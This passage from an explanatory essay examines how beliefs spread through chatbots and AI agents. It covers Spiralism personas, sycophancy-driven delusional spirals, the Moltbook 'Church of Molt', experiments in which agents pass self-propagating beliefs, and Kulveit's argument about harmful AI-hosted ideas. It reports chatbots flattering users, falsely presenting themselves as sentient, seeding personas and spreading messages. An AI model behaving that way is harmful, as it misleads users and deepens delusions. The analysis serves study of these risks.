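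The effects also faded. When the same researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders, and they found no detectable effect on a new donation. By contrast, Thomas Costello and two colleagues reported in 2024 that when an AI argued against conspiracy theories people believed, the drop in belief had not faded after two months. True beliefs might therefore last longer than other opinions people take from an AI, but those studies differed in subject, participants and delay.

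A direct test would require researchers to persuade some people of a true claim and others of a false one, then leave both groups alone for several months. Costello and colleagues could not do this with conspiracy theories in 2026 because, before the study ended, they corrected the people they had misled. Leaving people with a harmless false belief about physics or sourdough baking would be easier to justify.

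## Beliefs that spread through chatbots and AI agents

The persuasion experiments followed each person through at most a handful of conversations, so they can't show whether a belief that someone takes from an AI spreads to others. Since 2025, observers have documented two sets of quasi-religious ideas that did spread, one among people who talked to chatbots and the other on a social network for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out many steps on their own.

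Both seem to have stayed small, and people probably prompted much of what the AI systems wrote. Many of the claims are untestable, such as the claim that a chatbot is conscious, so whether they were true could have little effect on their spread. Even so, some writers expect ideas that AI systems copy to become more dangerous than ideas that need people to spread them.

### Spiral personas in 2025

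In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began saying on Reddit that their chatbot had woken up. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand. She found chatbots with personas that claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals and recursion, which they treated as symbols of consciousness and of unity among AIs. Lopez called this loose set of ideas "Spiralism". Users posted the chatbots' texts, founded online communities and sometimes let the persona write nearly all of their comments.

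The personas spread partly through prompts called seeds, which were meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. When Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, about half worked. Many users had therefore asked for a mystical persona, whether or not they realised it. But Lopez thinks GPT-4o also produced such personas when nobody had asked for one. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published insights the users had thought were theirs alone, which suggests that the themes came from the model. Users could also have picked up phrases from one another, since many read the same forums.

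Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, and then a sudden increase at the start of April. She suspects that a GPT-4o update on 27 March caused it, because the increase came before the late April update that many people blamed, which made the model flatter its users. The activity died down in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the company restored it within days after users campaigned to get it back. This timing is fairly good evidence that the model's design mattered, because public interest in mysticism is unlikely to have jumped in a single week.

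Nobody knows how many people took part. Lopez gives no count, and she could see only those who posted publicly. According to *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026), no estimate of the size of the 2025 spike is available yet. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so even 10,000 cases would be about one user in 19,000. The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into* describes the followers as a cult-like community, but Lopez is unsure how far the personas share a coherent ideology. She considers many cases harmless, though she thinks most personas did some damage by reinforcing false beliefs.

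### Why a chatbot's claim to be conscious is weak evidence

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations between chatbots and people who had developed delusions. Every participant treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one participant's logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience in its next three messages. A user's romantic interest can't change whether a chatbot is sentient, so these claims evidently depended on the conversation rather than the facts. Because the study included only people who had already developed delusions, it can't show how often ordinary users develop them.

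Chatbots that agree too readily can mislead careful people too. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives a formal model in which such a chatbot misleads a user who weighs evidence perfectly. It also cites almost 300 cases, collected by the Human Line Project, in which long chatbot conversations left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs.

Suppose a user gives an idea a 1% chance of being true and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to endorse an argument for a true idea as for a false one. Each endorsement then doubles her odds that the idea is true, and after ten she is 91% confident. If the chatbot endorses everything, none of those endorsements was evidence, and her only mistake was her assumption about the chatbot.

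Lopez compares harmful personas to parasites. One of her readers objected that people who think a chatbot is a suffering mind have an obvious reason to help it, and that describing them as infected hosts is like describing Christians without mentioning that they think Christianity is true. Another reader replied that the pattern of spread doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, because the personas that spread best will claim to be sentient whether or not they are. The two points are compatible. Users pass the texts on because they believe them, but, as Griffiths and Wilkins argued about religion, this spread is not evidence that the claims are true.

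### The Church of Molt

Moltbook, a forum on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026. Software ran the agents every few hours to read and write posts, and owners could give each agent a personality. On the second evening, a post announced that the Church of Molt was open and offered 63 seats for prophets. The resulting mock religion, Crustafarianism, acquired five tenets and a theology that treated consciousness as a kind of moulting.

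Crustafarianism attracted far more attention from journalists than from agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) studied 27,269 agents and found 50 forums about religion. The best known, for Crustafarianism, had 153 posts and 51 subscribers, or about 0.2% of the agents. Posts hostile to humans also received publicity, but the study found only 646 of them, compared with 13,644 friendly ones.

Researchers disagree about whether AI agents or people started Crustafarianism. *Agents in the Wild* calls the religion organic, while *Let There Be Claws* (2026) leaves open whether prompts or interaction between agents produced the religious language. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind it. He reasoned that an agent acting alone should post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it would make the timing less regular. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five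 posts, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. He classed the 15% of agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 55% with a ratio above 1 as under human influence. The account that founded Crustafarianism posted irregularly. After a 44-hour shutdown that required owners to log their agents in again, the religion's share of posts fell from 0.51% to 0.18%.

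The measure probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent can wake on schedule and decide not to post. If it posts with probability *p* each time it wakes, Li's measure comes to

√(1 − p)

An agent that posted on half of its wakes would score 0.71. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three quarters of them. The shutdown could distort the scores further if the calculation included that gap. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, except during the shutdown, would then score about 1.1, and Li would class it as under human influence.

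Li treats the shutdown as his main check on the method, but he explains it in two incompatible ways. In one passage, he says the irregular agents return first because the regular ones must wait for their owners to log them in. In another, he says the regular agents resume without that help, before people return. He also takes the founding post's absurd humour as a sign that a human wrote it, although language models easily write that kind of joke.

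There are better reasons to suspect human involvement. Li reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and that journalists found a flaw that let anyone post as any agent. A person could easily have written the founding post, but nobody has shown that one did. Whoever wrote it, few agents took up the idea. On average, 91% of the posts and comments on the themes that made Moltbook famous were new posts rather than replies, so there is little sign that agents persuaded one another to take up those themes.

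### What ideas keep as AI systems pass them on

Experiments can remove the uncertainty about human prompting. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield had ChatGPT retell stories from earlier experiments on people, with each retelling based on the one before. Like people, the model tended to keep content that was negative, threatening, social, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically counterintuitive. In the by-product account, that last preference helps explain why people remember gods and spirits. Language models learn from human writing, so their retellings may favour many of the same false ideas that human retellings do.

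Jérémy Perez and colleagues ran longer chains in 2024 and found that texts drifted more strongly towards a model's own tendencies when the instructions left the task open-ended than when they tightly constrained it. These tendencies resemble the attractors that Sperber described in human culture.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents would pass on a belief or goal along with the urge to spread it. The beliefs included a love of whales, concern for AI welfare, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI. An automated process wrote many versions of each and kept those that spread best. In one experiment, the researchers gave a belief to one of six agents working together on a software project. In another, agents met in pairs and then forgot the conversation, so a belief could survive only if an agent had written it into its files. The researchers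 followed chains of these conversations for up to ten steps.

Beliefs spread to some extent in both experiments. Harmful beliefs spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted them completely. Agents with no task or settled identity were more susceptible than busy ones, which often failed to pass the message on. More capable models tended to resist better, but there were exceptions.

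Many of the beliefs changed as they spread. A message about AI rights lost its demand for rights, until only the image of a chain of minds recognising one another remained. A message about agents' dependence on American technology became one about their dependence on a common type of computer. In some chains, the message kept spreading just as well after its original content was gone. Beliefs lasted longer when agents passed on a written text word for word, much as scripture can keep a doctrine stable among people who would otherwise retell it in their own way.

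Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that talk of consciousness, resonance and persistence kept appearing, whatever the messages were about. This makes it more plausible that the spiral themes of 2025 reflected tendencies in the models. But a language model had written the variations, and newer models may have learned from the 2025 posts themselves. Lopez reports that many spiral manifestos were explicitly meant to enter the training data of later models.

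An idea grows in a network only if each carrier passes it on to more than one other agent on average. If it succeeds in a share *p* of meetings, each carrier must meet more than 1/*p* agents, so an idea that succeeds 2% of the time needs more than 50 meetings per carrier. A short warning about self-spreading ideas reduced the success rate almost to zero, and some warned agents persuaded others to drop the message. When the researchers built a copy of Moltbook, messages that relied on persuasion alone failed to spread, partly because unrelated posts drowned them out. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start such a message, but none was very successful.

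These results are reassuring about harm, but they don't show that true beliefs spread better than false ones. The beliefs were mostly values and loyalties, and the researchers did not compare true messages with false ones. The warning to distrust ideas that promote their own spread might also stop an agent from passing on an accurate safety notice that included a request to share it.

### A simulated network of humans and AIs

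In *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024) simulated a video platform with 20 "humans" and 10 "AIs". All 30 were simple programs, not real people or language models. Each held a belief numbered from 0 to 9, sent numbered messages and saw four messages at a time. They were more likely to adopt beliefs close to their own. Their messaging strategies evolved to attract views, with a penalty for messages that contradicted the sender's belief.

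When the AIs had no special abilities, they received about a third of the views, which matched their share of the population. When they also posted more often, evolved faster and had more influence on recommendations, they received over 80%. Their share of views rose to 95% when the platform gave the most weight to influence.

Winning views did not always mean changing beliefs. When the researchers fixed every AI's belief at 0, 48% of the humans ended up with that belief, compared with 5% when the AIs had no advantages. Adding all the other advantages raised the figure only to 49%, while those advantages without the fixed belief produced 10%. In this simulation, propaganda worked mainly because a third of the population had a fixed belief. The share of humans who adopted the AIs' belief was highest, at 85%, when each human took its beliefs from only a few channels.

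In the model, none of the ten beliefs is more accurate than the others, and no one gets feedback from the world. If belief 0 were true, the same result would describe a successful public education campaign. The simulation shows how persistence and narrow trust can spread a belief regardless of its accuracy, but its percentages aren't forecasts for real platforms.

### Why harm to people might limit beliefs less

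In *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that copying by AI systems removes a limit on how harmful a belief can be. Ideas have always needed people to remember and repeat them, so a belief that destroyed its believers, such as the prophecy behind the Xhosa cattle-killing, tended to disappear with them. He compares such beliefs to a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to spread well.

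A virus that lives mainly in one species faces no such limit on the harm it does to another species that it occasionally infects. Kulveit thinks AI systems could become the main hosts for some ideas, with people as the occasional ones. He gives an early, harmless example. In 2024, Google's AI recommended putting glue on pizza because of an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems later cited the article. Kulveit thinks most such ideas are more likely to persuade people to spend their resources spreading them than to kill people outright. He also thinks people's votes and money offer little protection if an idea has changed what they want.

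A small model shows what difference AI copying could make. Suppose that in each period the believers in a harmful idea win new converts equal to a share *b* of their number, and the idea removes a share *d* of them. If *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.4, the group shrinks by 10% a period and eventually vanishes. Now suppose that chatbots also convert *m* = 1,000 people each period. The number of believers settles where gains equal losses:

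m / (d − b) = 1,000 / (0.4 − 0.3) = 10,000

The idea then removes 4,000 people every period for as long as the chatbots keep supplying converts. Even if it removed 80% of believers each period, there would still be 2,000 of them. But if the developers stop the chatbots from promoting it, the idea dies out as before. Withdrawing GPT-4o seems to have reduced the spread of spiral personas, but its users persuaded OpenAI to bring it back.

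### Objections to Kulveit's argument

One reader objected that the Xhosa are a strange example of extinction, since they now number more than nine million. But Kulveit's argument requires only that the prophecy died out, which it did. The same reader also argued that the reasoning proves too much. Most of the world's ideas have never depended on Xhosa people to spread them, so by this logic those ideas should have evolved to be as incompatible as possible with Xhosa survival.

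Another reader answered that such ideas would have no reason to be hostile to the Xhosa and might be indifferent. This meets the objection to Kulveit's argument but narrows his conclusion, because removing a limit on harm makes extreme harm possible without making it likely. *Persona Parasitology*, an essay that applies the biology of parasites to spiral personas, similarly says that once people no longer help to transmit an idea, nothing selects against harm to them, but it is unclear whether harm would follow. It gives one reason for concern, that many of the worst human pandemics came from animals. However, people have little reason to notice the animal viruses that do nothing, so this pattern may make the risk look higher than it is.

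Harm to believers may also have limited the spread of false beliefs less than Kulveit supposes. A third reader mentioned that toxic elixirs of immortality stayed popular in China for centuries because the damage was often too delayed to discredit them. Bloodletting is a similar case. If people have always kept dangerous beliefs when the harm was slow to appear, AI copying would matter most for beliefs that do quick and obvious damage, and those are the beliefs people are best at noticing.

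When a reader asked for concrete paths to harm, Kulveit suggested that people might come to see AIs as humanity's rightful successors and hand over their resources. They might also plug themselves into machines that provide constant pleasure, or accept steadily tighter limits on their freedom in the name of safety. The reader found the list useful but not alarming, since people already use their wealth badly in many ways. The examples describe what a harmful belief might contain, but don't explain why AI systems would favour it over the many other ideas they could repeat.

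One reader also objected that social media already spreads ideas whether or not the believers prosper, and the results have not been catastrophic. The reader put the chance of a catastrophic version of Kulveit's scenario at perhaps 10% if people have trustworthy AI advisers, but thought things would probably go wrong without them.

*Persona Parasitology* makes testable predictions. If selection is strong, distinct types of persona should have appeared by late 2026, and those that depend on a lasting relationship with one user should do less harm than those that spread through public posts. If the personas all still look alike by then, that would, by the essay's account, be evidence against strong selection.

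### Correcting a trusted adviser

Truthful AI advisers could help people avoid many false beliefs, but people would need some way to know which advisers were truthful. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes two ways this could fail.

First, a tool may steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. Developers can improve a forecasting tool by comparing its predictions with what happens, but they can't check in the same way whether an explanation of a difficult concept is right or merely satisfying. If they train a system on answers that people find helpful, it may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Using other AI systems as judges doesn't solve the problem if the judges make subtle errors too.

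The second is that misplaced trust may become hard to undo. People adopt tools they trust, and widespread use makes a tool seem more trustworthy. A mediocre adviser that arrived early could keep its position by recommending itself over its rivals. Users could correct their misplaced trust only if they found out about the errors, and the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned little about their adviser without feedback.

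Competition between AI systems could supply some of the missing feedback. Suppose three AI advisers each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, then when one is wrong, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the others disagrees with it. But if all three make the same mistake on 8% of questions, disagreement can expose at most a fifth of each adviser's errors. Systems that learn from the same websites may well share mistakes, as the glue recipe suggests. A user who sees two advisers disagree also still has to work out which is right.

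Forethought is hopeful that people can build tools to help with this. As AI takes over more of the research, a funder with enough computing power could develop good tools for checking claims quickly. Forethought recommends making the tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. Organisations that can't afford to build such tools could publish tests of other people's, which would cost less and put pressure on larger developers. Early versions deserve particular care because people may keep trusting the tools they trust first.

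These measures should work best for claims that can eventually be checked. People can come to trust a forecasting tool because of its record, just as they can lose trust in a prophecy when the predicted date passes without the event. Whether an AI is conscious is much harder to check. Forethought warns that people could hand over the future to digital minds that feel nothing, or mistreat digital minds that do feel, and a confident adviser could lead them into either mistake.
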